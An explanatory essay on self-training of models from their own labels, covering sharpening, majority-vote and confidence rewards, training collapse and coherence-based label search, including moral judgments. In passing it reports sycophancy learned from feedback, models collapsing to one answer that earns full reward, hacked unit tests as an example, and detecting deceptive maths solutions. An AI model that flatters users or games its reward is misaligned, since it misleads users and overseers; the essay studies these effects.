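With too few pseudo-labels, the student misses too much of the signal, and with too many, it picks up the noise again. Zeinalpour and Najafi calculate which numbers of pseudo-labels, m, help the student, assuming that the inputs vary a lot in a few directions and progressively less in others. Depending on the noise and how fast the variation falls, the student may improve at every m below the number of parameters, within one interval, or within two separate ones. They cite a large 2025 study of language models in which adding more teacher-labelled examples eventually eliminated the student's advantage. Their theory doesn't cover such networks, so the similarity is suggestive at most.

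This kind of filtering removes errors that came from the teacher's small, noisy training sample, so it also differs from the correction in Lang and colleagues' theorem. If every version of the teacher would label newsletters as spam because the true labels it learned from were biased, there is no particular reason to expect a smaller batch of pseudo-labels to correct that mistake in the student.

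### Mistakes that students do learn

In *Residual-as-Teacher* (2026), Yamamoto and Wainwright study a student trained on data from a different population to match the predictions of a teacher with a fixed bias, such as one that smooths too heavily. For a broad family of such models, they prove that the student's error stays above a positive constant however much data the student gets.

Yamamoto and Wainwright propose using the teacher to predict the student's errors instead of the answers. In each round, the student makes predictions on labelled data, the teacher learns to predict how far off they are, and the student adjusts its predictions on the unlabelled data accordingly. Suppose a teacher always captures 80% of whatever it tries to fit. A student that copies it stays 20% off, while one that uses it to estimate errors is 20% off after one round, 4% after two and 0.8% after three. They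 prove that the approach can reach the best possible error rate in the same setting where copying fails, but it needs true labels in every round.

*Pseudo2Real* (2025) describes speech recognition systems that learn a new accent from a teacher's transcripts of unlabelled speech. If the teacher consistently mistranscribes a rare word or an accented pronunciation, the student learns the same error, and filtering by confidence doesn't correct it.

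*Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) studies a related case, in which both the teacher and the unlabelled data carry a misleading correlation, such as one tied to a demographic group. It proposes training the student on the weak labels, then retraining it on the examples where it is most confident, with a loss designed to tolerate wrong labels. Burns and colleagues had found no benefit from that loss on its own. Retraining on the most confident examples will probably help only if the student's confident answers are less biased than its teacher's.

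Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* that when a language model is trained on feedback, simplicity may determine which errors in the feedback it learns. A pretrained model may already have a good idea of the intended behaviour, and if that is the simplest explanation of the feedback, the model could learn it despite scattered errors. But a flaw in the feedback can also be simple. Sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, is a simple rule that can account for a lot of the feedback.

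Harris and colleagues tested a related case by fine-tuning a small language model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on articles written from openly progressive or conservative viewpoints. Another language model, acting as grader, rated 82.0% of its responses to paired political questions as even-handed before training and 49.8% afterwards. When each training prompt described the slant of its article and the test prompt asked for an unbiased response, the figure was 64.8%. It was 49.4% when the descriptions were shuffled, so their content produced the improvement. The grader was closely related to the model that wrote the training articles, and Harris and colleagues treat the results as evidence only of the direction of the effects, not their size. The method also requires someone to identify and describe the bias, which a model training on its own labels has no obvious way to do.

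## What happens when a language model rewards its own preferred answers?

A classifier picks from a short list of labels, but a language model writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, so each question has an enormous number of possible answers, and the model gives every one of them some probability. In self-training, the model writes several answers to a question, a score computed from the same model ranks them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The score replaces the pseudo-label. It can be the probability the model gives to an answer, the share of its other answers that agree, or the model's written verdict when prompted to act as a judge.

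As with the mail filter, the score contains no information that the model didn't already have. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2024) gives the best-known explanation of why such training might still help.

### Sharpening

Suppose a model starts its answer with token A 60% of the time and with token B 40%. After A it has ten equally likely ways to continue, and after B only one. The likeliest answer starts with B and has a probability of 40%, while each answer that starts with A has only 6%. Greedy decoding, a common method that takes the likeliest token at each step, would start with A and produce one of the 6% answers.

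Computing the probability of a finished answer is easy, but finding the most likely answer can be computationally intractable. Training can do some of this search in advance. Huang and colleagues call this sharpening, meaning any process that shifts a model's probability towards the answers with the highest score. In their main analysis, the score is the logarithm of the probability that the original model gives to the whole answer.

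A language model can be trained on its own preferred answers in two ways. The first draws N answers to each question, keeps the most likely one and fine-tunes the model on it. The second uses reinforcement learning, with each answer's log-probability under the original model as its reward and a penalty, weighted by β, for moving far from that model. The ideal solution to the second method raises every original probability to the power 1 + 1/β and rescales the results to add up to 1. If two answers start at 0.6 and 0.4, they end at 0.69 and 0.31 when β is 1, and at 0.99 and 0.01 when β is 0.1. In both cases the more likely answer gains probability whether or not it is correct.

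Sharpening therefore improves a model only if the answers it rates highest also tend to be good. Huang and colleagues call this a "tacit assumption" of their framing, and they tested it with seven models on six tasks, mostly mathematics, science and logic questions. In every combination of model and task they examined, correct answers tended to have higher log-probabilities than wrong ones. Choosing the most likely of 50 answers was always more accurate than drawing one at random. Compared with greedy decoding, it was more accurate for at least one model on each task but less accurate in other cases. Accuracy sometimes fell as they drew more answers, because the model was too weak for its probabilities to be a useful guide or because the rule favoured short answers, which have higher probabilities but leave out the reasoning steps.

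Huang and colleagues also trained two models on their own likeliest answers. Phi3.5-Mini's accuracy rose by 19% relative to greedy decoding on competition mathematics, 12% on logic puzzles and 2% on school arithmetic problems. Mistral-7B's rose by about 9% on competition mathematics, with an uncertainty of more than 5. These figures probably overstate the gains a little, since the researchers chose combinations that had looked promising without training and reported accuracy at the best point in each run.

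### The coverage condition

A method that samples answers can only reinforce an answer that turns up. If the likeliest answer has a probability of 1%, 50 samples include it about 39% of the time and 300 samples about 95% of the time. Huang and colleagues measure this difficulty with a coverage coefficient:

C = average over questions of 1 / (probability of the model's likeliest answer)

If that probability is 10% on half the questions and 1% on the other half, C is (10 + 100)/2 = 55. The questions on which the model spreads its probability most thinly contribute most to the average.

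They prove that in the worst case the number of samples has to grow in proportion to C. It also grows with the logarithm of the number of candidate models and, ignoring logarithmic factors, with 1/ε², where ε is the share of questions on which the trained model may still give its original favourite a probability of 50% or less. The threshold is 50% because greedy decoding is certain to find any answer with a higher probability. The fine-tuning method nearly matches this minimum number of samples, so no method of the same kind can do much better in the worst case.

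The guarantees also require other assumptions. For the fine-tuning method, some candidate model must be able to reproduce the pattern of best-of-N answers. For the reinforcement learning method, the most likely answer must be more likely than every other answer by at least a fixed factor, because two almost equally likely answers receive almost the same reward. If the models also have a simple enough structure, a version that deliberately explores unusual answers can avoid the dependence on C altogether.

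C describes the model's preferred answer, which may be wrong. Huang and colleagues did find that 50 samples almost always included a correct answer on their tasks, but several of those tasks were multiple-choice or true-or-false, where 50 random guesses would nearly always include one too.

### Does repetition make up for a bad start?

*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extends the analysis from one round to many. The reward is again the log-probability, but now it comes from the current model, so it changes after every round. The coverage coefficient appears again as the policy condition number, written κ₀ for the starting model.

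Their first theorem concerns a single round with n training examples. It counts a question as a failure if the trained model gives its own likeliest answer a probability of 50% or less. For some hard cases, whatever the algorithm, the share of failures is at least on the order of

√(κ₀ × log(number of candidate models) / n)

κ₀ grows very quickly with answer length. If the likeliest token has a probability of 0.9 at each of 100 steps, the whole sequence has a probability of about 1 in 38,000, so a single round with only tens of thousands of examples could fail on a substantial share of questions.

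The second theorem covers T rounds. With high probability, the share of questions on which the final model gives its own likeliest answer a probability of 1 − δ or less is at most on the order of

1/(γδ√n) × [1/√c + √κ₀ / (1 + √(nc))^((T − 1)/2)]

Here c is the lowest probability that the model gives to its most likely answer on any question in any round, and γ is the smallest gap in log-probability between the most likely answer and the second most likely. Only the last term depends on the starting model, and it shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds. With n = 10,000 and c = 0.01, it is 121 times smaller after five rounds than after one. Fu and colleagues conclude that repeated rounds overcome a poor starting model.

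The definition of c weakens this conclusion. Because c covers every round, including round 0, 1/c is at least as large as κ₀, so the decaying term can never exceed the fixed term. With c = 0.01, the fixed term is 10 and the decaying term starts at 10 or less, so even unlimited repetition can at most halve the bound. Fu and colleagues also give a formula for the number of rounds needed to remove the influence of the start, log(cκ₀) / log(1 + √(nc)). Since cκ₀ is at most 1, the result is never above zero, which would mean that no rounds are needed. The theorem also takes c and γ as given for all future rounds, so it assumes much of the stability it is meant to explain.

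Both theorems define the "optimal" answer as the one to which the model itself gives the highest probability, not by an outside standard such as a correct solution or a human judgment. In the second theorem, this is the final model, whose most likely answer may differ from the starting model's. A model that is certain of a wrong answer to every question therefore has a condition number of 1, the best possible value, and no failures. Fu and colleagues say that the early rounds "are not aimed at fitting an external true preference", yet they describe the result as a safeguard against a flawed model amplifying its own biases. Their proof gives conditions under which a model becomes certain of its answers, but it doesn't show that the answers get better, and the paper contains no experiments that test this.

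Assuming that the answer the model ends up preferring is usually right would supply the missing step, but that is what someone running the loop would want to find out.

### Five votes on a yes-or-no question

Majority voting is an easy way to see what sharpening does to accuracy. The model answers a question several times, and the most common answer becomes the pseudo-label. Huang and colleagues found that voting generally gave larger gains than log-probabilities, perhaps because a vote combines all the lines of reasoning that lead to the same answer.

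Take yes-or-no questions and five samples per question. If each sample is right with probability p, the vote is right when at least three of them are. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the general formula, which for five samples is

10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

For p = 0.6 this comes to 68%, and for p = 0.4 it comes to 32%. Now suppose that the model has a 60% chance of being right on 70% of the questions and a 40% chance on the other 30%. Its average accuracy is 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 40% = 54%. If each round trains the model to be right exactly as often as the vote was, accuracy changes like this:

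| Round | On the 70% of questions | On the other 30% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 60% | 40% | 54.0% |
| 1 | 68.3% | 31.7% | 57.3% |
| 2 | 81.3% | 18.7% | 62.5% |
| 3 | 95.2% | 4.8% | 68.1% |
| 4 | 99.9% | 0.1% | 70.0% |

Average accuracy rises by 16 points, which looks like a success on its own, but accuracy on the second group falls from 40% to almost zero. The model's confidence in its favourite answer also rises from 60% to 99.9% on every question, although that answer is right on only 70% of them.

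With enough votes, the majority answer is almost certainly right if each vote has more than a 50% chance of being right. The average chance here is 54%, but accuracy doesn't tend to 100% because the condition has to hold for each question separately. Neighbours in the ring of newsletters could correct one another, but nothing in this loop links one question to another.

Average accuracy can also fall, even if it starts well above 50%. If the model has a 90% chance of being right on half the questions and a 45% chance on the rest, its average starts at 67.5% and tends to 50%. The average always tends to the share of questions on which the model's most likely answer is correct. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves more generally that, when majority votes are the reward, the probability of the most likely answer converges to 1 whether or not that answer is correct.

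With more than two possible answers, the right one wins a vote if it is the most common, even without a majority. If a model is right 20% of the time and its wrong answers are all different, the right answer will usually win.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, split the error of a vote into variation from having few samples and a bias that would remain with unlimited samples. In their example, five-sample votes are wrong on 42.7% of questions, and bias accounts for 30 of those percentage points. They consider the bias generally impossible to identify without outside supervision, so their method addresses only the effects of the variation. It matched or beat the strongest competing method in 24 of 30 tests.

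Requiring stronger consensus wouldn't reveal the bias either. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) warns that voting can amplify noise when the consensus is weak, and it accepts positive labels only when agreement is strong. That should help when weak agreement is a sign of error, but in the example both groups of questions produce the same 60–40 split of answers, so the rule would treat them alike.

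### Majority vote as a reward

*TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), short for test-time reinforcement learning, applied the idea directly to test questions without the correct answers. The model wrote 64 answers to each question, and each answer earned a reward of 1 if it matched the most common one and 0 otherwise. The model then trained on 32 of these answers, and the vote was repeated as the model changed.

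| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (hard competition problems) | 12.9% | 40.2% |
| AMC (easier competition problems) | 35.6% | 68.1% |
| MATH-500 (mixed competition problems) | 46.7% | 83.4% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 29.1% | 27.7% |

On MATH-500 the gains came close to those from training on the true answers. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so the gain there was about eight more correct answers. Some of the improvement probably has little to do with mathematics. Before training, a smaller model from the same family scored only 25.9% on the easiest of MATH-500's five difficulty levels but 36.3% on the middle one. It also wrote its longest answers to the easiest problems, averaging about 2,300 tokens, and training cut them to about 600. It may often have solved a problem before training but failed to stop and state its answer properly. But models with extensive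 earlier training improved too, including DeepSeek-R1-LLaMA-8B, which went from 51.7% to 69.2% on AIME.

On AIME, the initial votes were right on only 37% of questions, yet 92% of the rewards were correct. Zuo and colleagues explain that the model's wrong answers were scattered, so when the vote settled on one of them, all the others still earned 0, as they should. They consider this a main reason the training works.

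The 92% reward accuracy makes the signal look better than it is. Suppose that among 64 answers the most common one is wrong and appears 6 times, the right one appears 3 times, and the other 55 are wrong and all different. Then 55 of the 64 rewards are correct, or 86%. But the only answers with a positive reward are wrong, so the update moves probability towards a mistake.

The trained model's individual answers beat the original model's majority votes on every benchmark where the two were compared. If training had only made the most common answer to each question more common, as in the worked example, accuracy would not have risen much above that of the original votes. Questions share the same network weights, so learning from those with correct votes can change the most common answer on others. Training on one benchmark also raised scores on the rest. Shared weights could spread errors too,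 and the model got slightly worse on GPQA. GPQA is multiple-choice, so wrong answers are more likely to agree. Other models improved on it, but by less than 5 points.

### Confidence alone as a reward

A model can also be rewarded for confidence alone. In *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning*, Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues (2025) use the negative entropy of the model's predictions as the reward. Entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, so the reward is highest when the model is nearly certain of every token it writes. The method uses neither votes nor true answers. Except on school arithmetic, they trained and tested on the same questions.

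Training the model with a reward for format alone tested whether it was only learning to put its answer in the right format. The other comparisons were a majority-vote reward, as in TTRL, and a reward chosen by coin flip.

| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Average over five benchmarks | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50.2% | 11.0% |
| Random reward | 52.8% | 15.6% |
| Format reward | 52.8% | 15.6% |
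| Majority vote | 55.9% | 17.2% |
| Confidence | 57.7% | 27.0% |

The random reward produced about a third of the average gain from the confidence reward, so gains of a few points are weak evidence that a reward is useful. The confidence reward did beat the format reward in 25 of 30 combinations of model and benchmark, although some margins were tiny. Its large lead on AIME is about three problems out of 30.

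Prabhudesai and colleagues found that confidence and accuracy rose together during training. The link was strongest for tokens near the end of an answer and weak for those at the beginning. They acknowledge that a model can be confidently wrong and that overconfidence can make the method "fail catastrophically".

### When the reward rises and accuracy collapses

In the worked example, the worst outcome is that the model always gives the answers it originally preferred. Real training can have a worse outcome because the vote only measures whether answers to the same question agree. A model can therefore earn the maximum reward by giving one fixed answer to every question.

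In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on three sets of mathematics problems, rewarding it for matching its own most common answer, and tested it on competition problems from outside those sets. With each set, accuracy peaked at about double its starting level. With two of them, the peak matched the accuracy achieved by training on true answers. With the third and largest, DAPO, which has 17,398 hard problems, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then fell sharply, while training on true answers kept improving the model. Longer training on one of the other sets led to a similar collapse.

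The reward jumped just as accuracy collapsed, so it provided no advance warning. At the same time, the model's outputs moved abruptly away from those of the original model. After the collapse, the model wrote almost random text followed by the same final answer to every question.

*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a stranger version of the failure in a smaller model trained on science questions. Asked how to prepare a sugar solution, the model correctly worked out that the solution needed 68.4 grams of sugar, then gave 0 as its final answer. It also answered 0 to a question about a spinning wheel after deriving the right formula. Both answers earned the full reward because all the samples agreed.

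Training with confidence rewards can also collapse. *Co-rewarding* (2025) compared three ways for a model to reward itself, including majority vote and entropy, and all three collapsed on both training sets. Under majority vote, the answers became very short, and the accuracy of the pseudo-labels rose briefly before falling to nearly zero. Under the entropy reward, the model repeated a few tokens until it reached the length limit. A version that also used reworded questions typically did better than majority voting, whether the voting used the original questions, the reworded ones or both.

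Zuo and colleagues saw no such collapse on their test questions. Shafayat and colleagues suspect this is because small test sets run out of new questions. When they trained on the 30 AIME problems, the model soon gave the same answer to a given problem every time. All the samples then earned the same reward, so the training signal nearly vanished and accuracy stopped changing. With thousands of fresh problems, training keeps rewarding agreement, and the model may find it easier to learn to give one answer to every problem than to learn to solve them.

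Three remedies were tested on DAPO. The first was to stop training at the peak. Accuracy peaked at nearly the same step on every test set, so true answers for just 1% of the problems were enough to find it. The second was to train only on the easiest third of the problems. Picking the problems where the votes agreed most, which needs no true answers, delayed the collapse, and the model kept improving over three passes through the data. It reached about the same accuracy as training on the whole set with true answers.

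The third remedy took all the majority votes from the original model before training and never updated them. Training became stable and reached about the same accuracy as with changing votes. Fixed votes remove the reward for drifting towards the same answer to every question, but any question that the original model usually got wrong keeps its wrong label throughout training.

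## Does making judgments agree with one another make them more accurate?

A majority vote compares a model's answers to a single question, so it can't show whether the winning answer conflicts with the model's answers to other questions. Suppose a model labels it wrong to read a friend's diary but fine to read a friend's private letters. Even without a true label, you can suspect that one of these labels is a mistake. Some newer methods therefore look for labels that are coherent across a whole set of questions, where coherence is how well a model can predict each label from the others.

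### Searching for labels that predict each other

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) introduced internal coherence maximisation (ICM). The method starts from a pretrained model, which has learned to predict text but has not been further trained as an assistant. Each task consists of claims to mark true or false, such as a maths problem with a proposed solution, and no correct labels are supplied.

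ICM gives a score to a whole set of provisional labels:

score = α × (mutual predictability) − (number of contradictions)

To compute mutual predictability, the algorithm hides one label, prompts the model with all the other labelled examples, and records the log probability the model assigns to the hidden label. It repeats this for every example and adds up the results. The researchers define contradictions with simple rules for each task. For instance, two different answers to one maths problem can't both be right, and answer A can't be better than B if B is better than A.

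Wen and colleagues illustrate the score with four claims:

- Lying is more harmless than honesty.
- Honesty is more harmless than lying.
- Hacking unit tests (cheating the automatic checks on a program) is more harmless than writing correct code.
- Writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests.

The rules require opposite labels within each of the two pairs, which leaves four possible sets of labels. Two sets favour honesty in one pair and cheating in the other, so their labels predict each other badly. The other two favour the same thing in both pairs, either honesty or cheating. Coherence narrows the options to these two, and the concept of harmlessness the model learned in pretraining makes the honest set more probable.

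With 2,000 claims there are 2^2000 possible sets of labels, far too many to try, so the algorithm builds one up gradually:

1. It gives random labels to about eight examples and repairs any contradictions.
2. It picks another example and gives it the label that the model finds more probable after seeing all the current labels.
3. If this creates a contradiction, it tries the permitted combinations of labels for the clashing pair and keeps the one with the highest score.
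4. It keeps the change if the score rises. If the score falls, it sometimes keeps the change anyway, which helps it escape from poor early guesses. With the published settings, a change that costs 5 points has a 61% chance of surviving at the first step and about 2% at the thousandth.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4, sometimes returning to examples it has already labelled.

The researchers then fine-tune the pretrained model on the finished labels, so the teacher and student are the same network at two times.

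Step 3 matters more than the formula suggests. With α at its usual starting value of 50, a contradictory pair lowers the score by only 2 points, while a drop in one label's probability from 0.9 to 0.8 lowers it by about 6. Without any consistency rules, the search on one task almost always ended by giving every example the same label, which made the labels perfectly predictable but useless.

Hiding each label while the model predicts it also changes how confirmation bias can arise. Unlike in ordinary self-training, a label can't reinforce itself, so scattered errors tend to be corrected by the correct labels around them. A systematic error can survive because the model can predict it from the other wrong labels in its group. If the search has already marked a hundred newsletters as spam, the model will predict that the next one is spam too.

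### What the search recovers

Wen and colleagues tested ICM on three main tasks. In TruthfulQA, a model judges whether answers to questions that invite common misconceptions are true. In GSM8K verification, it judges whether solutions to school maths problems are correct. In Alpaca, it judges which of two replies to a user is more helpful and harmless. The table gives the accuracy of Llama 3.1 models on test examples, first without labels and then after fine-tuning on labels from three sources.

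| Task | No labels | ICM labels | GPT-4o's labels | Human or true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 60% | 90.9% | 81.9% | 92.0% |
| GSM8K verification | 48% | 77.0% | 75.1% | 78.1% |
| Alpaca | 50% | 68.0% | 65.2% | 65.5% |

On the first two tasks, ICM nearly matched training on true labels. The researchers found this suspicious, so they reran the algorithm on a copy of the data with the labels deleted, and one of them replicated the findings with separate code and a different model. On Alpaca, each pair's human label came from one crowd worker, while the reference standard was the majority verdict of four people. ICM therefore predicted the majority verdict slightly better than a model trained on single opinions did, which is a more modest result than identifying the reply that was really better.

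They also trained a reward model for a version of Claude 4 Sonnet, using 5,000 pairs of replies with ICM labels, and compared the resulting assistant with one trained on production-grade human labels. The two scored about the same on average, with the ICM version better on chat and safety and worse on maths and code. However, the scores came from another of Anthropic's reward models, so they measure agreement with people only indirectly.

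A control in the ICM experiments suggests that coherence matters in its own right. Models did worse when prompted with labels that were as accurate as ICM's but had their errors placed at random. In the weak-to-strong experiments, by contrast, students handled random errors much better than a teacher's patterned ones. The difference is probably due to scale. A prompt holds perhaps 160 examples, too few for random errors to average out, and each error makes it harder to tell which concept the labels follow. ICM's errors at least follow the model's own version of the concept.

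ICM fails when the intended concept isn't salient to the model, meaning that the model wouldn't naturally use it to sort the examples. To show this, Wen and colleagues pretended to prefer poems that mention the sun. They asked the model which of two poems was better and always counted the one containing "sun" as the right answer. ICM did no better than guessing. Neither the poems nor the word "better" indicates that the sun matters, so making the labels agree with one another couldn't reveal that preference.

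ICM's elaborate search may not be essential. Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues tested simpler methods against true labels on the same datasets to find out which parts of ICM matter. In one, the model labels the examples, then relabels them with its own previous labels in the prompt, for several rounds. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) report in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* that this produces labels about as accurate as ICM's with much less computation.

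Contamination is harder to rule out because Meta hasn't released Llama's pretraining text, which may contain the benchmark questions with their answers. Wen and colleagues point out that Llama scored close to chance on the tasks without any labels. This is only weak evidence against contamination, because ICM is designed to elicit knowledge that the model doesn't show when asked directly, which could include memorised answers.

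### Coherence as a short description

Why should labels that fit together be accurate? Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, give a theoretical account. They consider a complete set of answers, one to each question, and define its coherence as

log₂ P(a₁) + log₂ P(a₂ given a₁) + log₂ P(a₃ given a₁ and a₂) + …

Here P is the probability under a prior, normally a pretrained model. The sum is the logarithm of the probability that the prior assigns to the whole set. With the sign reversed, it is roughly the number of bits needed to encode the set using that prior. Answers that follow a pattern the prior makes likely take few bits, so the most coherent set is the most compressible one.

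In their example, 30% of people put mayonnaise on both burgers and fries. The rest choose mustard or something else for burgers and ketchup or something else for fries, with 17.5% in each of the four combinations. Mustard is more popular than mayonnaise on burgers, and ketchup is more popular than mayonnaise on fries, both by 35% to 30%. But mayonnaise on both is the most likely combination and takes 1.74 bits to describe, compared with 2.51 for mustard and ketchup.

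The example also shows that more coherent answers can be less accurate, even when the prior is exactly right. If you had to guess a stranger's sauces, answering mayonnaise twice would give you the best chance of getting both right, but answering mustard and ketchup would get more individual answers right on average, 35% instead of 30%.

The proofs apply when there are also some true labels. With probability 1 − δ, the true accuracy of every possible set of answers lies within

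√((2 × bits + 1.44 + log₂(1/δ)) / 2N)

of its accuracy on N randomly chosen questions with true labels. With 1,000 labels and 95% confidence, the margin is 11 percentage points for a set that takes 10 bits, 23 points for 50 bits and 71 points for 500 bits. A compressible set that does well on the labelled questions will therefore probably do well on the others. A set that takes hundreds of bits might have fitted the labels by luck.

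The prior determines how many bits each set takes, so the next question is which prior to use. Qiu and colleagues prove a lower bound on accuracy in the worst case, in which the prior enters only through one term:

−√(2/(N × L)) × (mismatch)

L is log₂(1/δ). The mismatch is the average number of extra bits needed to describe the true answers because the prior differs from the process that generates them. The best prior by this measure is the one closest to that process, and they argue that a pretrained language model is the closest available because it has learned from the largest sample.

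This result is weaker than it may sound. It holds only when L is far larger than the number of bits that typical answers take, so if they take 50 bits, L might have to be 500. The bound also contains a term −√(2L/N), which at L = 500 subtracts 100 percentage points with 1,000 true labels and 10 points with 100,000. With 100,000 labels, a prior that is worse by 20 bits lowers the bound by only another 0.4 points. The choice of prior therefore makes little difference to the guarantee wherever the theorem applies.

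Qiu and colleagues also acknowledge that maximising a lower bound doesn't make a method the best in practice, because subtracting a positive number from a valid bound gives another valid bound that could be optimised instead. They add that they haven't compared coherence with other regularisers.

The theorem also leaves out the most surprising case, in which ICM uses no true labels, because its bounds are uninformative when N is zero. For this case, the paper offers the conjecture that a pretrained prior already contains the effect of its training data, so maximising coherence alone amounts to fitting that data while penalising complexity. This equivalence should hold only for a suitable number of new questions, because too many would outweigh what the prior has learned. The argument depends on two approximations that the paper doesn't prove.

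Their own method picks a question, samples a new answer while the model sees its current answers to other questions, and repeats. Over 40 rounds, a 1-billion-parameter Llama model's accuracy on school maths problems rose from 24.9% to 35.6%, averaged over 100 runs. Accuracy within a run peaked at 45.9% on average, but finding the peak requires knowing the true answers. Early versions sometimes collapsed onto a narrow set of coherent but poor answers, so the researchers drew half of the new samples from the model's original state.

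### Reflective equilibrium and coherent falsehoods

Qiu and colleagues connect coherence to reflective equilibrium, an idea from the philosopher John Rawls. To reach it, a person compares their general principles with their verdicts on particular cases and revises either or both until no inconsistencies remain. Someone might hold that lying is always wrong, but also that it would be right to lie to a murderer about where the victim is hiding. They can add an exception to the principle or give up the verdict. Either change restores coherence, so coherence alone doesn't determine which is better.

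Philosophers have also debated whether beliefs may support each other, since such support could be circular. ICM's score allows mutual support because it predicts each label from all the others, while the version of coherence that Qiu and colleagues use predicts each answer only from earlier ones.

Suppose, in the sauce example, that only 1% of people choose mayonnaise for both foods and nobody chooses it for just one. Each choice then predicts the other with certainty, so the pair gets the highest possible mutual predictability. Under the other definition, it scores much worse than mustard and ketchup because it takes 6.6 bits, compared with their 2.0. A rare but closed system of beliefs, such as a conspiracy theory in which every claim supports the rest, could in principle get the best score under ICM in the same way.

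Qiu and colleagues answer the objection about conspiracy theories by arguing that the prior constrains the search. A pretrained model has been trained on a great deal of factual text, so a false set of beliefs usually conflicts with something it has learned. This argument requires the true answers to be more coherent under the prior than a typical set of answers drawn from it. They accept that the search may otherwise settle on a coherent falsehood. Even if the condition holds, an unusually coherent false set could still score higher than the true answers when there are no true labels to show that it is wrong.

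One experiment supports using agreement between answers to detect deception. GPT-5 wrote honest solutions to hard maths problems and also solutions that were wrong but convincing. A small model with 0.6 billion parameters gave the deceptive solutions higher probabilities when it judged each one alone. But when it saw several solutions on related topics together, the honest ones made each other more probable, and measuring this effect separated the two kinds much better. GPT-5 wrote the deceptive solutions on request, so it's unclear whether this measure would detect deception that arises naturally.

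Another experiment shows that answers can converge on an unsuitable style. Claude 3.5 Haiku repeatedly answered 16 questions, 12 about science and 4 about emotional troubles, while seeing its own answers to the others. Over 2,048 rounds, the scientific answers drifted towards the style of the emotional ones, until the model described photosynthesis as "a sacred invitation". The researchers measured style, not accuracy, and say they chose the clearest of three set-ups.

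They also argue from history that ideologies we now reject, such as the defence of slavery, almost always turned out to be incoherent when people encountered new ideas, in this case universal human rights. But that conflict showed only that one of the two views had to change. A defender of slavery could restore coherence by denying that everyone has those rights, and some did. Qiu and colleagues leave open whether the prior and the available evidence are enough to determine a single best equilibrium.

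### Eliciting moral judgments without human labels

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei, 2026) is the most direct test of ICM on moral questions. It uses four pretrained models: Llama-3.1 with 8 and 70 billion parameters, Mistral-7B and OLMo2-13B. The comparisons include the same models without labels, chat versions with and without labelled examples in the prompt, and models fine-tuned on human labels.

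The 2,024 test claims, such as "It's polite to quit a job with no notice", came from Norm Bank, a collection of about 1.7 million crowd judgments of everyday conduct. ICM labelled at least 81% of them correctly with every model, beating all the pretrained and chat baselines, including Llama-3.1-8B, which was barely above chance without labels. Fine-tuning on ICM's labels slightly outperformed fine-tuning on human labels for three of the four models. That comparison may not be a fair one, because the paper describes the models trained on human labels as chat models, whereas those trained on ICM's labels were pretrained models.

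The next test used ETHICS, a benchmark of short scenarios. In commonsense items, someone describes an action, such as feeding a neighbour's dog expired meat, and the model decides whether it was clearly wrong. In deontology items, the model decides whether an excuse is reasonable, and in justice items, whether someone has a good reason to claim that they deserve something. In utilitarian items, it chooses the more pleasant of two situations.

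ICM did best on commonsense morality, where accuracy rose from 65% to 86% with Llama-3.1-8B and from 67% to 96% with Mistral-7B. On deontology and justice, accuracy rose from about 58% to 80% with Llama-3.1-8B and from below 80% to 94% with Llama-3.1-70B. Accuracy on utilitarian items rose much less, from 52% to 60% with Llama-3.1-8B, 49% to 60% with Mistral-7B and 76% to 82% with Llama-3.1-70B.

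Alizadeh and colleagues attribute the weak utilitarian results to the difficulty of weighing consequences. One of their examples compares two afternoons of hide-and-seek with a younger brother. In one he giggles whenever someone finds him, and in the other he gets tired enough to nap without whining. A model could consistently order hundreds of such pairs by the brother's pleasure or by the narrator's relief. As with the sun poems, agreement among the labels can't show which ordering the crowd used.

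The third test measured social bias. It combined 38 statements based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with 213 identities to make 8,094 claims, such as "women have the right to equal pay". Pretrained models failed on 12.0% of the claims on average and chat models on 9.9%, while ICM failed on 4.1%. Errors fell most, by more than 60%, in categories including race, appearance and socioeconomic status, and least for religion, sexual orientation and gender identity.

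This test suits ICM unusually well. The expected answer for a given right is the same for every identity, so the most predictable set of labels is also the correct one. Some of the claims are also ambiguous. Seven of the 38 statements describe abuses, such as that a group's members "are arbitrarily arrested, detained, or exiled". A model that marks this as true of people from North Korea may be describing the world accurately, yet the scoring presumably counts it as an error. When the researchers changed the claims to say what people *should* have, error rates fell for every model. They conclude that the models have learned human aspirations against bias, but the clearer wording may explain part of the improvement.

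Alizadeh and colleagues used ICM to label 4,000 Norm Bank examples, trained a reward model on them, and used that model to label the rest of the roughly 199,000 training examples. The final reward model reached 71.3–75.4% accuracy, close to that of a reward model trained on human labels. A language model trained against it won 71.7% of comparisons with one trained against the human-supervised reward model. The account of this test doesn't identify the judge, so the win rate is hard to interpret.

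### How much the moral results show

The first two tests measure accuracy against the judgments of crowds of people. Norm Bank's creators describe it as a record of participants' views, not a guide to right conduct. The ETHICS scenarios come mainly from English-speaking crowd workers in the United States, Canada and Britain, whose opinions probably appeared many times in the models' pretraining text. High accuracy therefore shows that a model can reproduce these people's verdicts without labels, but not that the verdicts are correct.

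The benchmark is also limited to items on which enough raters agreed, for example four out of five. This makes the scores more reliable, but it removes the ambiguous questions, on which a coherent set of labels could most easily favour one side.

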